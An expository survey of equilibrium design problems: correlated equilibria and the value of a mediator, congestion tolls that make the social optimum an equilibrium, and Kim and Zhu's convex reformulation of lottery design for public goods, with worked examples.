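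Players who learn from repeated play may reach a correlated equilibrium without a mediator. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden (2008), in *Computing Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player Games*, mention a rule under which players switch actions in proportion to how much they regret not having used the alternative. Under this rule, play converges to the set of correlated equilibria, but Papadimitriou and Roughgarden know of no way to steer it towards the best one.

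*On the Value of Correlation* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2008) measures how much a mediator can add by dividing the best total payoff in a correlated equilibrium by the best in a Nash equilibrium. The ratio is 9/8 in Chicken, and at most 4/3 in any game with two players, two actions each and no negative payoffs. With a third player, or a third action for one of the players, it can be arbitrarily large.

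Conitzer and Sandholm's game shows how badly the bound can fail. The game is built from a formula, here one in which every clause involves three different variables. The mediator draws a variable for each player, independently and uniformly at random. If the variables differ, separate coin tosses decide whether each player hears the variable or its negation. If the variables are the same, both players hear the same literal.

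The recommendations never contradict each other, so each player gets n − 1. Given any recommendation, the other player's literal is about any particular variable with probability 1/n and makes any particular clause true with probability at least 1/n. A player who names a variable or a clause instead therefore gets at most n − 1, and switching to another literal or the fallback does no better. The best correlated total is 2n − 2 for every such formula, satisfiable or not, while the best Nash total may be as low as 2ε.

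The planner can sometimes reach a higher total by allowing players some gain from disobeying its recommendations. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* (2026) finds that the best welfare is a concave, piecewise linear function of the gain allowed. In Chicken, if each driver may gain up to δ on average by ignoring the recommendations, the bound on a rises to (1 + δ)/2 and the best total is 10.5 + 1.5δ, which reaches the social optimum of 12 at δ = 1.

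### When correlation adds nothing

In a two-player zero-sum game, the payoffs always sum to 0, so every equilibrium is equally good for a planner who cares only about the total. A planner who favours one player gains nothing from a mediator either, because Gilboa and Zemel prove that each player gets the same payoff in every correlated equilibrium as in every Nash equilibrium. If a player expected less than the value of the game, the amount that this player can guarantee, at least one of the mediator's recommendations would bring less than the value on average. The player could then do better by switching to an action from the strategy that guarantees the value, so the recommendations would not form a correlated equilibrium.

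The gap also closes in some potential games. A potential is a single function whose change equals a player's change in payoff whenever only that player changes action. Neyman (1997), in *Correlated Equilibrium and Potential Games*, considers games in which each player chooses from a convex set, such as all outputs between 0 and 1, and the potential is smooth and concave. Every correlated equilibrium is then a mixture of points that maximise the potential. If the potential is strictly concave and the sets are also closed and bounded, there is only one correlated equilibrium, which is also the only Nash equilibrium, so the relaxation is exact whatever the planner's objective.

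Each player could respond to any recommendation by moving a small step from it towards the maximiser of the potential. In a correlated equilibrium, no such step raises the player's payoff on average. Adding up these steps over all players shows that a small joint move towards the maximiser doesn't raise the potential on average either. But the potential is concave, so it rises along the way to its maximiser from any point that is not itself a maximiser. The mediator can therefore only recommend maximisers.

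The two firms that choose their outputs at the same time are an example. If they produce x and y and the price is 1 − x − y, their profits are x(1 − x − y) and y(1 − x − y), and

x + y − x² − y² − xy

is a strictly concave potential. Its maximum is at x = y = 1/3, where each firm earns 1/9. No mediator who can only make recommendations can raise their joint profit above 2/9, although they would earn 1/4 if someone could dictate their outputs.

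Chicken also has a potential, 2p + 2q − 3pq, but it is not concave, because it equals 2 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1) and only 1.25 halfway between them.

Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv (2026), in *Extreme Equilibria*, report that Ui in 2008 and Cao, Tan and Zhou in 2025 extended Neyman's uniqueness result beyond potential games. They also prove that, except for special payoffs, correlation can raise the total payoff of any Nash equilibrium in which at least three players randomise.

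The argument is easiest to follow when n players have two actions each and all of them randomise, so that all 2ⁿ combinations of actions have positive probability. The correlated equilibria form a polytope with at most 2n incentive inequalities, and a corner of it gives positive probability to at most 2n + 1 combinations. With three players, that is at most 7 of the 8 combinations, so the Nash equilibrium is not a corner. A linear objective that has a unique maximum over the polytope attains it at a corner, so some correlated equilibrium is strictly better than the Nash equilibrium. With two players, there are 4 combinations and the limit is 5, so the argument does not apply.

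### Games with many players

The linear program has one unknown for each combination of actions. With 30 players and two actions each, there are more than a billion combinations, and the payoff table contains about 32 billion numbers. Many such games have a much shorter description. In a congestion game, for example, each player chooses a set of roads, and the delay on a road depends only on how many players use it. An algorithm that is fast relative to the size of the full table can be far too slow relative to the size of this description.

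Papadimitriou and Roughgarden show how to find some correlated equilibrium in polynomial time for many kinds of compactly described games. Their method could fail to find an exact equilibrium, a problem Jiang and Leyton-Brown (2013) fixed in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*. However, finding the best correlated equilibrium is NP-hard in congestion games, scheduling games and several other classes.

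The proof for congestion games uses the exact cover problem. Given 3n elements and m triples of them, the question is whether some n of the triples cover every element exactly once. Each element becomes a road, and each triple becomes a driver who can take either the three roads in the triple or a shared bypass. Each road takes 1 hour with one driver and 2 hours with more. The bypass takes 3 hours with up to m − n drivers and 4 hours with more.

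No driver can need less than 3 hours, so any outcome in which all m drivers need exactly 3 hours is an equilibrium. Such an outcome requires n of them to use triples that do not overlap, which is an exact cover. With six roads and the triples 123, 456 and 345, the best total is 9 hours. With 123, 345 and 156, every two triples overlap, and the best total is 11 hours.

The leader-controls-all relaxation is just as hard here, because a planner who could direct every driver would still have to decide whether a total of 3m hours is possible. The hardness therefore does not come from the equilibrium condition. *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation* also uses outcomes that are best for every player at once to prove that its welfare function is NP-hard to compute, even when the planner allows no gain from deviating.

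The best correlated equilibrium can still be computed efficiently in some large games. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden give polynomial-time algorithms for anonymous games, in which a player's payoff depends only on the player's own action and on how many others choose each action. Describing such a game with thirty players and two actions each takes only 1,800 payoffs instead of 32 billion. They also give algorithms for games on tree-like networks, where each player's payoff depends only on the player's own action and those of their neighbours. Jiang and Leyton-Brown's *A General Framework for Computing Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Compact Games* gives a more general condition under which such algorithms exist, and it can be applied to any compact description of a game.

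## Tolls that make the social optimum an equilibrium

The planner in the last section had no instruments and could only hope that the players would settle on the best equilibrium. A planner with tolls can change which outcomes are equilibria. Suppose the planner may set a toll on every road and wants the lowest total travel time. As a bilevel problem, the planner chooses the tolls, the drivers settle into a Wardrop equilibrium in which each minimises time plus toll, and the planner counts the hours. It is often possible to avoid solving this problem directly, in two steps:

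1. Drop the inner condition and route every car so that total travel time is as low as possible. This is the leader-controls-all relaxation. It is a convex problem if the total time spent on each road is a convex function of the traffic there.
2. Look for tolls under which the resulting flow is an equilibrium.

If the second step succeeds, the flow and the tolls are feasible for the bilevel problem and attain the value of the relaxation, so they are optimal and the relaxation gap is zero. This argument does not count toll payments as a cost, which is reasonable if the planner can return the money to the drivers, for example in equal shares.

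### Beckmann's potential and the marginal-cost rule

Let vₑ be the traffic on road e and Sₑ(vₑ) the travel time there. Beckmann's potential is

Σₑ ∫₀^(vₑ) Sₑ(s) ds,

the general form of the function that Pigou's drivers minimise without meaning to. The slope of the potential in vₑ is Sₑ(vₑ), the current travel time on the road. Moving a little traffic from one route to another therefore changes the potential in proportion to the difference between the two routes' travel times. At a minimum, no such move lowers the potential, so no used route is slower than any alternative. The converse also holds, because the potential is convex when travel times never fall as traffic grows.

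A toll τₑ adds the linear term τₑvₑ to the potential. Klimm and Matuschke (2026) use this in *When to Identify Is to Control* to treat tolls as a way to steer an optimisation problem towards a chosen solution.

The planner minimises a different function, the total travel time Σₑ vₑSₑ(vₑ). Its slope in vₑ is

Sₑ(vₑ) + vₑSₑ′(vₑ).

Here Sₑ(vₑ) is the time that one more driver spends on the road, and vₑSₑ′(vₑ) is the delay which that driver causes to everyone else on it. Drivers take no account of the delay. The marginal-cost rule makes them pay for it:

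τₑ = vₑ · Sₑ′(vₑ), with vₑ taken at the social optimum.

Time plus toll on each road then equals the slope of the planner's objective with respect to traffic on that road. At the optimum, no shift of traffic between routes lowers total travel time, so no used route has a higher sum of slopes than any alternative. With the tolls in place, this means no driver can reduce their time plus toll by switching routes, which is the equilibrium condition. Pigou proposed such charges in 1920, and Beckmann and co-workers proved in 1956 that they make the optimum an equilibrium.

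In Pigou's example, the wide road's travel time is constant, so its toll is zero. The narrow road takes x hours and carries half the traffic at the optimum, so its toll is 1/2 · 1 = 1/2. If drivers value an hour at one unit of money, the narrow road costs them 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, the same as the wide road. The potential with the toll is (1 − x) + x²/2 + x/2, and its slope, x − 1/2, is zero at x = 1/2. Total travel time falls from 1 to 3/4.

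The rule requires the planner to know how much traffic to expect. *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klimm and Scarsini, 2017) considers a planner who expects only 1/4 of a unit of traffic on Pigou's roads. All of it should take the narrow road, so the marginal-cost toll is 1/4. If a full unit arrives, 3/4 of it takes the narrow road and the total time is 1/4 + 9/16, or about 0.81, compared with an optimum of 0.75. A toll of 1/2 would have been right in both cases. With up to 1/2 a unit of traffic, everyone still takes the narrow road because its travel time plus toll is at most 1, and with more traffic the toll keeps the flow there at 1/2.

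Fixed tolls that make the social optimum an equilibrium at every volume of traffic exist in any network whose travel times have the form t + a·vᵝ, where v is the traffic on a road and β is the same for all roads, although some of the tolls may have to be negative. For any other travel-time function, Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues construct a network of two parallel roads in which no fixed tolls do this.

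### Drivers who value time differently

The marginal-cost toll on the narrow road equals the value of half an hour of a driver's time. If 30 per cent of the drivers value an hour at €20 and the rest at €8, the rule would require a toll of €10 for the first group and €4 for the second, and the planner would have to know which group each driver belongs to.

Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden (2003), in *Pricing Network Edges for Heterogeneous Selfish Users*, proved that one toll per road is enough to produce the target flow when all drivers share an origin and a destination and everyone minds paying at least a little. Their proof uses a rule that adjusts any set of tolls. It raises the toll on a road with more traffic than the target, up to a large cap, and lowers it on a road with less, but never below zero. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, this rule leaves some set of tolls unchanged. The hard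 part is to show that, with a high enough cap, these tolls produce the target flow and are not stuck at the cap or at zero.

This argument shows that the tolls exist but gives no fast way of finding them. Linear programming duality does, provided that there are finitely many types of driver. Let type i value an hour at βᵢ, and let xᵢₑ be the traffic of type i on road e. Fix the target flow v*, so that the travel times Sₑ(vₑ*) become plain numbers, and solve

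minimise Σᵢ Σₑ βᵢ · Sₑ(vₑ*) · xᵢₑ subject to Σᵢ xᵢₑ ≤ vₑ* for every road e,

where each type's traffic must also get from its origin to its destination. The target flow now acts as a set of road capacities, and the multipliers of these capacity constraints are the tolls.

In the example, the target is half the traffic on each road, so the narrow road takes half an hour and the wide road an hour. The linear program assigns the narrow road to the drivers who value time most, which are all the €20 drivers and enough €8 drivers to make up another 20 per cent of total traffic. A little more room on the narrow road would let another €8 driver save half an hour, worth €4, so the multiplier is €4. With a €4 toll, the narrow road costs an €8 driver €4 in time plus the toll, which equals the €8 in time on the wide road, so the driver is indifferent. A €20 driver prefers the narrow road because it costs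 €14 in time and toll, compared with €20 in time on the wide road.

If the two groups were equally large, any toll from €4 to €10 would work. In general, when travel times are convex functions, the tolls that induce the optimum are the solutions of a small system of linear inequalities, so the planner can choose among them, for example to collect as little money as possible. Without convexity, even the first step, finding the optimal flow, can be hard. Cole and colleagues note that no polynomial-time algorithm does this for arbitrary continuous, non-decreasing travel times unless P equals NP.

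In 2004, Fleischer, Jain and Mahdian used linear programming duality to extend the existence result to networks with many origins and destinations, as did two other groups at about the same time. Tolls can also induce some flows other than the social optimum. They can induce a given flow if and only if every capacity constraint is tight at the optimum of the linear program. *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Traffic Routing via Interpolated Traffic Assignment* (2021) applies the same linear program to compromises between short total travel times and fairness among drivers.

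### Price support and zero duality gap

This argument does not depend on roads. *Pricing in Resource Allocation Games Based on Lagrangean Duality and Convexification* (Harks, 2019) gives a general theorem that also covers markets, trading networks and data traffic. Each player i picks an option xᵢ from a set, and that option uses amounts gᵢ(xᵢ) of the resources. The planner has a target u for the total use of each resource. Let πᵢ(xᵢ) be player i's cost when total use is u, with players taking u as given. Prices λ ≥ 0 support the target if there are choices x* that use exactly u in total, and each xᵢ* minimises πᵢ(xᵢ) + λ·gᵢ(xᵢ), player i's cost including payments.

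The associated optimisation problem, which Harks calls the master problem, is to

minimise Σᵢ πᵢ(xᵢ) subject to Σᵢ gᵢ(xᵢ) ≤ u.

Its dual replaces the limits by prices. For given λ, let μ(λ) be the minimum over all choices x, within the limits or not, of

Σᵢ πᵢ(xᵢ) + λ · (Σᵢ gᵢ(xᵢ) − u).

Choices within the limits make the term after λ zero or negative, so μ(λ) is never above the optimal value of the master problem. The dual looks for the prices that make μ(λ) as large as possible. The theorem is that prices λ and choices x* support u exactly when

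- x* is feasible for the master problem and its cost Σᵢ πᵢ(xᵢ*) equals μ(λ), so that the duality gap is zero, and
- x* uses all of u, so that every resource limit is tight.

Both directions of the proof rely on rearranging the function inside μ(λ) as

Σᵢ [πᵢ(xᵢ) + λ·gᵢ(xᵢ)] − λ·u.

Each bracket depends on only one player's choice, and λ·u is a constant, so minimising the whole function is the same as letting each player minimise its own cost, including payments.

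Suppose first that λ and x* support u. Every player minimises its own bracket, so x* minimises the whole function, and μ(λ) is the function's value at x*. Total use is exactly u, so the term with λ is zero and μ(λ) = Σᵢ πᵢ(xᵢ*). Since μ(λ) is a lower bound on the sum of the πᵢ for every feasible alternative, x* minimises that sum within the limits and the duality gap is zero. Harks compares this half to the first welfare theorem of economics, by which a market equilibrium maximises total welfare.

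Suppose that x* is feasible and its cost, Σᵢ πᵢ(xᵢ*), equals μ(λ). The function's value at x* is at least μ(λ), because μ(λ) is the minimum, and at most Σᵢ πᵢ(xᵢ*), because x* stays within the limits. These two bounds are equal, so x* attains the minimum, and every player is making its best choice at the prices λ. If the limits are also tight, so that total use is u, the prices support the target. The same argument shows that any resource with spare capacity has a price of zero.

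Tightness rules out target flows with needless detours. If some cars in the target flow drive round the block before setting off for the station, the master problem has better solutions that leave part of the target flow unused, and no tolls can support the target. A social optimum contains no needless detours when travel times are positive, and for a traffic flow the master problem is a linear program, so its duality gap is zero. The relaxation gap of the toll-setting problem is therefore also zero.

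The theorem does not assume convexity, so it also applies when players cannot be split. Suppose two bridges have room for one vehicle each. A lorry must cross both, for a trip worth 3, and a van can use either, for a trip worth 2. The best outcome is to let only the lorry through. Keeping the van away requires a toll of at least 2 on each bridge, but then the lorry would pay at least 4 for a trip worth 3. No tolls support the best outcome, so there is a duality gap. Tolls of 1.5 per bridge give the lowest dual value, 3.5. The planner could reach that value only by sending half a lorry across both bridges and splitting the van between them.

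Amin, Jaillet and Wu (2021), in *Efficient Carpooling and Toll Pricing for Autonomous Transportation*, find the same condition in a model of riders who share cars on roads with limited capacity. Tolls and payments that support an equilibrium exist exactly when the linear relaxation of the planner's problem has a whole-number solution. If all riders dislike sharing to the same degree, such a solution always exists on series-parallel networks, which are built by repeatedly joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. The condition can fail on a network shaped like Braess's.

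### Traffic that changes over time

The Wardrop model describes steady traffic, but in a rush hour the travel time on a road depends on when a driver enters it, and a planner may want tolls that change by the minute. Graf, Harks and Schwarz (2026), in *Tolls for Dynamic Equilibrium Flows*, extend the duality approach to this case. They fix a target flow over time, compute the travel times it produces, and minimise the drivers' total cost at those travel times without exceeding the target on any road at any moment. The unknowns are functions of time, so the problem has infinitely many variables. Part of this work, for networks with one origin and one destination, appeared in 2025.

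Because travel times are fixed, drivers who leave at different times could all reach a junction at the same instant, and the flow there would not be well defined. To avoid this difficulty, which does not arise in the steady model, Graf and colleagues allow only departure patterns for which it does not happen. When the problem has zero duality gap, tolls can induce the target if and only if some optimal solution reproduces it, as in the steady case.

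When all drivers share a destination, the test simplifies to whether every loop that carries traffic out of the destination and back has zero cost for every type of driver. Tolls can therefore induce every flow if no road leads out of the destination. For a single destination, the paper also proves that the duality gap is zero when drivers' costs are weighted travel times and the traffic lasts for a limited period. For several destinations, it assumes a zero gap.

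### As few tollbooths as possible

The two-step method assumes that the planner can put a toll on every road at no cost. If only certain roads may have tolls, there may be no tolls that induce the social optimum, and Hoefer and co-workers proved in 2008 that finding the tolls that minimise total travel time is then NP-hard. A planner who can toll any road may still want as few tollbooths as possible. Linear programming can find tolls that induce the optimum, but minimising the number of non-zero tolls is a combinatorial problem.

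Basu, Lianeas and Nikolova (2015), in *New Complexity Results and Algorithms for the Minimum Tollbooth Problem*, prove that it is NP-hard to come within a factor of 1.1377 of the smallest number of tolled links that makes the social optimum an equilibrium, even with one origin, one destination and travel times of the form ax + b. Their proof is a reduction from the vertex cover problem, which asks for the smallest set of nodes in a graph that touches every link.

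Each node becomes a small piece of road network with two routes through it, and the optimal flow uses both. One route is a direct road that takes 3 hours, and the other is a chain of three roads that take 1, 0 and 1 hours. Tolls must make time plus toll equal on the two routes. A toll of 1 on the middle road does this, and so does a toll of 1/2 on each outer road. Bypasses around the outer roads rule out a single toll of 1 on either of them.

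For every link in the graph, shortcuts connect the chains of its two nodes and avoid both middle roads. If each chain has a toll only on its middle road, a driver can take the first road of one chain, a half-hour shortcut and the last road of the other chain, which takes 2.5 hours in total and avoids both tolls. The social optimum would then not be an equilibrium, so at least one of the two nodes needs two tolls. The minimum number of tolls is therefore one per node plus one for each node in the smallest vertex cover. For a triangle, that is 3 + 2 = 5.

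The problem stays NP-hard even if the planner is allowed to close all roads that the optimal flow does not use. For series-parallel networks, however, Basu and colleagues give an exact algorithm whose running time grows with the cube of the number of roads.

The task becomes easier under a stricter requirement. Klimm and Matuschke look for a set of roads on which tolls, possibly negative, can induce every feasible flow, for any travel-time functions that never decrease with traffic. A set of roads meets this requirement exactly when traffic counts on those roads alone determine the flow on all the others. With one origin and one destination, the smallest such set is easy to compute. One toll is enough on Pigou's roads, and two are enough on the five roads of Braess's network with the extra link.

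### When the drivers do not get the money back

On Pigou's roads, the toll of 1/2 reduces total travel time by 1/4 and raises 1/4 in revenue, but every driver still bears a cost of 1 in time and money. Nobody gains if the planner cannot return the revenue, or if the toll is itself a waste of time, such as a queue. In those cases, the planner should minimise total travel time plus tolls. No toll on the narrow road can bring this sum below 1, because the wide road always takes an hour and drivers use the narrow road only until it costs the same. The relaxation, in which the planner routes the cars and needs no tolls, still has value 3/4, so the relaxation gap is again 1/4.

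The waste is larger when travel time rises more steeply with traffic. If the narrow road takes x¹⁰ hours, drivers at the optimal flow spend only about 0.28 hours travelling in total, but they pay tolls equivalent to about 0.72 hours to sustain it.

*How Much Can Taxes Help Selfish Routing?* (Cole, Dodis and Roughgarden, 2005) proves that marginal-cost tolls never lower drivers' total cost, counting both time and tolls, when the travel time on every road has the form av + b, where v is the traffic on that road. At the optimal flow v*, the toll on a road is av*, so time plus toll is 2av* + b. Drivers therefore face the same costs as in an untolled network with travel times 2av + b. If half as many drivers used that network, in the same proportions as in the original equilibrium, each road would take 2a(v/2) + b = av + b. This is the original travel time, so the flow would be an equilibrium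 with the original cost per driver. Adding the other half of the drivers cannot lower that cost.

Other tolls can do better than marginal-cost tolls when drivers' payments are counted. In Braess's network with the extra link, everyone needs 2 hours without tolls. Marginal-cost tolls of 1/2 on the two congestible roads cut the journey to 3/2 hours but cost each driver 1/2, for a total of 2 again. A toll of 1/2 on the link also leads to the 3/2-hour journey, and nobody pays it because nobody uses the link, so the toll has the same effect as closing the link. Cole and colleagues prove that, with travel times of the form av + b, the best tolls do no better than the best choice of roads to close. With general travel times, tolls can do better than closures by a factor of up to half the number of junctions.

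Finding the best tolls is hard even in the affine case. Without tolls, the drivers' total cost is at most 4/3 of the best achievable, because the price of anarchy is at most 4/3. Cole and colleagues prove that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a smaller factor unless P equals NP. Their proof uses the problem of deciding whether a directed network has a route from s₁ to t₁ and another from s₂ to t₂ that share no junction. All roads in this network take no time. One unit of traffic enters the network by a road to s₁ that takes 1 hour or a road to s₂ that takes as many hours as there are units of traffic on it. The traffic leaves by a road from t₁, whose travel time in hours also equals its traffic, or a road from t₂ that takes 1 hour.

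If two separate routes exist, the planner can close all other roads with high tolls. Half the traffic then takes each route, at a cost of 1 + 1/2 = 3/2 per driver. Suppose instead that every pair of such routes shares a junction. Drivers who reach it through s₁ have already spent an hour, and in equilibrium there is no cheaper way to get there. Drivers who leave it through t₂ have at least another hour ahead of them, so their journey costs at least 2. The cost is also at least 2 per driver in the remaining cases, where all drivers share an entrance or an exit. An algorithm with a guarantee better than 2 ÷ 3/2 = 4/3 could therefore tell whether two separate routes exist.

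## A lottery whose design problem becomes convex

Tolls make people pay for the delay they cause others. Sometimes the planner has the opposite problem, and people do too little of something that benefits others, such as giving to a charity. A charity cannot tax anybody, but it can hold a raffle, and *Financing Public Goods by Means of Lotteries* (Morgan, 2000) showed that a raffle raises more than an appeal for donations. Designing a raffle is a bilevel problem because the planner sets the prize and the odds, and the ticket buyers then settle into a Nash equilibrium. *Optimal Bi-level Lottery Design for Multi-agent Systems* (Kim and Zhu, 2019) changed the odds so that this problem becomes an ordinary convex one.

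### Morgan's raffle

Player i buys tickets worth sᵢ, and total sales are S. The planner pays a prize R out of the sales and spends the surplus G = S − R on a public good, which everyone enjoys whether or not they bought a ticket. The good is worth hᵢ(G) to player i, where hᵢ rises with G at a decreasing rate. The player's expected payoff is

(sᵢ/S) · R + hᵢ(G) − sᵢ.

If sales do not cover the prize, the planner calls the raffle off and returns the money.

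The prize only moves money between players, so the total payoff is Σhᵢ(G) − G. It is highest at the G* where Σhᵢ′(G*) = 1, so that the last euro spent on the good brings the players one euro of benefit in total. For example, with two players and hᵢ(G) = 2 ln(1 + G), each hᵢ′(G) is 2/(1 + G), so G* = 3.

Without a prize, each player gives only until the benefit to that player of another euro falls to 1, which happens at G = 1. With a prize, a ticket has a second effect on the others, because it lowers their chance of winning. This harm offsets part of the benefit that they get from the extra money, so the buyer's private incentive moves closer to the social one. A player who buys tickets stops when

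R(S − sᵢ)/S² + hᵢ′(G) = 1.

If all n players buy tickets, adding up these equations and using S = R + G gives

Σhᵢ′(G) = 1 + (n − 1)G/(R + G).

The right-hand side is above 1 for every finite prize, so G stays below G*. Morgan proves that this is also true when some players buy nothing. As R grows, the last fraction shrinks to zero and G approaches G*. In the example, progress is slow:

| Prize R | Total sales | Public good G | Total payoff |
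|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.77 |
| 3 | 4.89 | 1.89 | 2.35 |
| 10 | 12.36 | 2.36 | 2.49 |
| 100 | 102.89 | 2.89 | 2.54 |
| Social optimum | | 3 | 2.55 |

Morgan also proves that the raffle has a unique equilibrium, and that it funds some of the public good whenever G* is positive, even if nobody would donate. The prize has to be a fixed sum. If it is a fixed share of sales, each ticket makes the prize larger for the other players but also harder for them to win. The two effects cancel, and the raffle raises no more than donations would. *Funding Public Goods with Lotteries* (Morgan and Sefton, 2000) reports laboratory experiments in which a lottery provided more of the public good than voluntary contributions did, and ticket purchases varied with the size of the prize, as the model predicts.

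### Offsets to the odds

Kim and Zhu let the planner choose an offset cᵢ ≥ 0 for each player and subtract it from that player's tickets when working out the odds. With C for the sum of the offsets, player i's share of the prize becomes

(sᵢ − cᵢ)/(S − C).

The shares still add up to 1. A player who buys fewer tickets than the offset has a negative share and pays a fine.

The planner minimises R + αC, where α ≥ 0 is the weight on the offsets, over the designs whose equilibrium has the highest possible total payoff. The problem can also include constraints on the tickets and the prize, such as a limit on what one player can spend, as long as they are convex in s and R. It therefore has an equilibrium inside one optimisation, which is itself inside another. Kim and Zhu cite the NP-hardness of bilevel linear programs as their reason for seeking a convex substitute.

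### Designs that reach the optimum

With offsets, a player who buys tickets stops when

R · [(S − C) − (sᵢ − cᵢ)]/(S − C)² + hᵢ′(G) = 1.

For a player who buys none, the left-hand side is at most 1. Suppose for now that everyone buys. Adding up the n equations gives

Σhᵢ′(G) = 1 + (n − 1)(G − C)/(R + G − C).

This is Morgan's equation, except that G − C has replaced G on the right. If a design reaches G*, the left-hand side is 1, so the fraction must be zero and C = G*. Conversely, if C = G*, then G = G* solves the equation, and it is the only solution because the left-hand side falls as G grows while the right-hand side rises. A design therefore reaches the social optimum exactly when its offsets add up to G*.

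It remains to rule out designs that reach G* while some players buy nothing. The conditions of all n players, added up, give C ≤ G*. If we add up only the conditions of the m players who buy, their marginal benefits hᵢ′(G*) sum to

1 + (m − 1)(G* − C)/(R + G* − C)

plus a term that is never negative and comes from the offsets of the other players. This sum is at least 1. But the marginal benefits of all n players add up to exactly 1, and those who buy nothing have positive ones, so the buyers' sum has to be below 1. The contradiction shows that everyone buys.

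Once C = G*, the difference S − C equals R, and the condition for each player reduces to

sᵢ = cᵢ + R · hᵢ′(G*).

The planner can compute hᵢ′(G*) in advance, so equilibrium purchases are affine in the prize and the offsets. In the example, offsets of 1.5 each give G = 3 for any positive prize, and each player buys 1.5 + R/2.

The offsets work because they make a ticket's two effects on other people cancel out. In Morgan's raffle with R = 3, another euro of tickets brings the other player 0.69 in benefits from the public good and costs that player 0.31 in expected winnings. With the offsets, both amounts are 0.5, so the buyer gains from another ticket exactly what the two players gain together. A marginal-cost toll on a road aligns private and joint gains in the same way.

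Each player's share of the prize is hᵢ′(G*), so their expected winnings are R · hᵢ′(G*) and their average payment, net of winnings, is cᵢ. The offsets therefore divide the cost of the public good among the players. Economists call a price equal to a user's own marginal benefit a Lindahl price. *Lotteries and Lindahl Prices in Public Good Provision* shows that a lottery with biased odds can charge such prices implicitly. In Kim and Zhu's design, the planner can charge them by setting cᵢ = G* · hᵢ′(G*).

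### The convex problem

The planner can now replace the equilibrium by the formula for sᵢ and

minimise R + αG* subject to C = G* and the side constraints at sᵢ = cᵢ + R · hᵢ′(G*),

with R > 0 and every cᵢ ≥ 0. A convex constraint stays convex when affine expressions replace its variables, so the whole problem is convex. The term αG* is a constant, which means that the weight α has no effect on the solution. Without offsets this step would fail, because the tickets depend on the prize in a more complicated way. In the example, Morgan's raffle gives

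G = [2 − R + √(R² + 20R + 4)]/4.

Suppose that player 1 in the example can spend at most 2 and that total sales must be at least 5. Since S = 3 + R, the sales requirement means R ≥ 2. The spending limit is c₁ + R/2 ≤ 2, so c₁ can be at most 1 when R = 2. The planner can then choose offsets of 1 and 2, and the players buy 2 and 3. A linear program with three variables is enough to find this design.

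Kim and Zhu's convex problem is an exact reformulation of the bilevel problem, although they describe their method as relaxing the bilevel problem through a convex approximation, including in the abstract of the published version, *Optimal Bilevel Lottery Design for Multiagent Systems* (2023). The first half of their proof shows that every design allowed by the convex problem is also allowed by the bilevel one, which makes the convex problem a restriction. The second half shows the converse, so the two feasible sets are the same. The theorem assumes that at least one design that meets the side constraints reaches G*.

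### Shifting electricity demand

Kim and Zhu tested the method on a standard model of a power grid with 30 nodes, or buses. Users draw power at 20 buses, 6 buses have generators, and 41 lines connect the buses. They raised demand by 30 per cent and left generation unchanged, so users had to move some consumption out of the peak hour. Each dollar of tickets represents a dollar's worth of shifted electricity, priced at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour. The user at bus i values the public good, which could be a more stable grid or a discount, at (100 + i) ln(1 + G).

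The side constraints are all linear. No user can shift more than its demand, the remaining demand cannot exceed generation, and no line can carry more than its capacity.

With these logarithms, 1 + G* is the sum of the 20 weights 100 + i, which is 2,318, so G* = $2,317. The solver returned a prize of $3,358 and, with α = 1, an objective value of $5,675. We can recover the prize from a single constraint. After the shift, demand exactly equals the generation of $18,921, which requires users to shift $5,675 in total. Total sales are G* + R, so the prize is R = 5,675 − 2,317 = 3,358. The other constraints affect only how the planner divides the offsets among the users. For example, the user at bus 30 has a weight of 130, so it buys its offset plus 130/2,318 of the prize, about $188.

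The paper gives two figures for the total payoff at the social optimum, $7,142 and $15,644. Only the second matches its formula, 2,318 ln(2,318) − 2,317.

The benefit functions in this study are assumptions, and no real users took part. Kim and Zhu cite field projects with ordinary lotteries, including one in Singapore that rewarded commuters for travelling off-peak and reduced peak demand by about 7.5 per cent. That is evidence that prizes can move people out of a peak, but not that people would respond to offsets as the equilibrium predicts.

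### Other ways to change the odds

A planner could also multiply each player's tickets by a weight. Franke and Leininger (2013), in *On the Efficient Provision of Public Goods by Means of Lotteries*, show that this is equivalent to a fair raffle in which each player pays an individual ticket price. With two players who differ, suitable weights reach G* with a finite prize. Franke and Leininger (2014), in *On the Efficient Provision of Public Goods by Means of Biased Lotteries*, prove that no weights do this when the players are identical, as they are in the example above. Offsets of 1.5 each are enough in that example.

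In their own example, the players value the public good at 3√G and √G, and G* is 4. If w is the weight on the second player's tickets, a design reaches G* when

4 = R(w − 1)(9 − w)/(3 + w)².

The smallest prize that satisfies this is 12, at w = 3, whereas with offsets any positive prize would work. The equation is also not affine in R and w, so substituting it into side constraints would not keep them convex. One advantage of the weights over the offsets is that a player who buys no tickets never pays a fine.

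Another option is to make each player's odds proportional to sᵢʳ, a power of their tickets. Morgan shows that with r above 1 a large enough prize overshoots G*, so some finite prize must reach it exactly. For identical players that prize is G*/(r − 1), or 6 in the example with r = 1.5. But powers between 1 and 2 can make the equilibrium hard to find. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) studies such contests for a prize alone, without a public good, where players may have different powers. Deciding whether such a contest has an equilibrium without randomisation is NP-complete in general, but takes polynomial time if the number of players with powers between 1 and 2 grows no faster than the logarithm of the total number of players.

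Even with r = 1, the planner may not know in advance who will take part. In *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (2026), a coordinator chooses how much the prize is worth to each player, and the equilibrium depends on how the players rank by their ratio of cost to value. Solving the problem directly would take a separate optimisation for every possible ranking. Kim and Zhu avoid this kind of search because everyone buys tickets in every design that reaches G*.

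### When the social optimum is out of reach

Suppose the law caps total sales in the two-player example at 2.5 and requires a prize of at least 0.5. Reaching G* = 3 would take sales of 3 + R, which is at least 3.5, so the convex problem has no feasible design, but the bilevel problem does. The surplus S − R can be at most 2, and the planner reaches 2 with R = 0.5 and offsets that add up to 1.75. Both sides of the summed equation are then 4/3, and each player buys 1.25 if the offsets are equal. The total payoff is 2.39, compared with 2.55 at the social optimum.

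Kim and Zhu's theorem does not cover this case, but the same equation suggests a repair. Fix a target G below G* and let k = (Σhᵢ′(G) − 1)/(n − 1). If k is below 1 and everyone buys tickets, a design reaches the target exactly when

C = G − kR/(1 − k).

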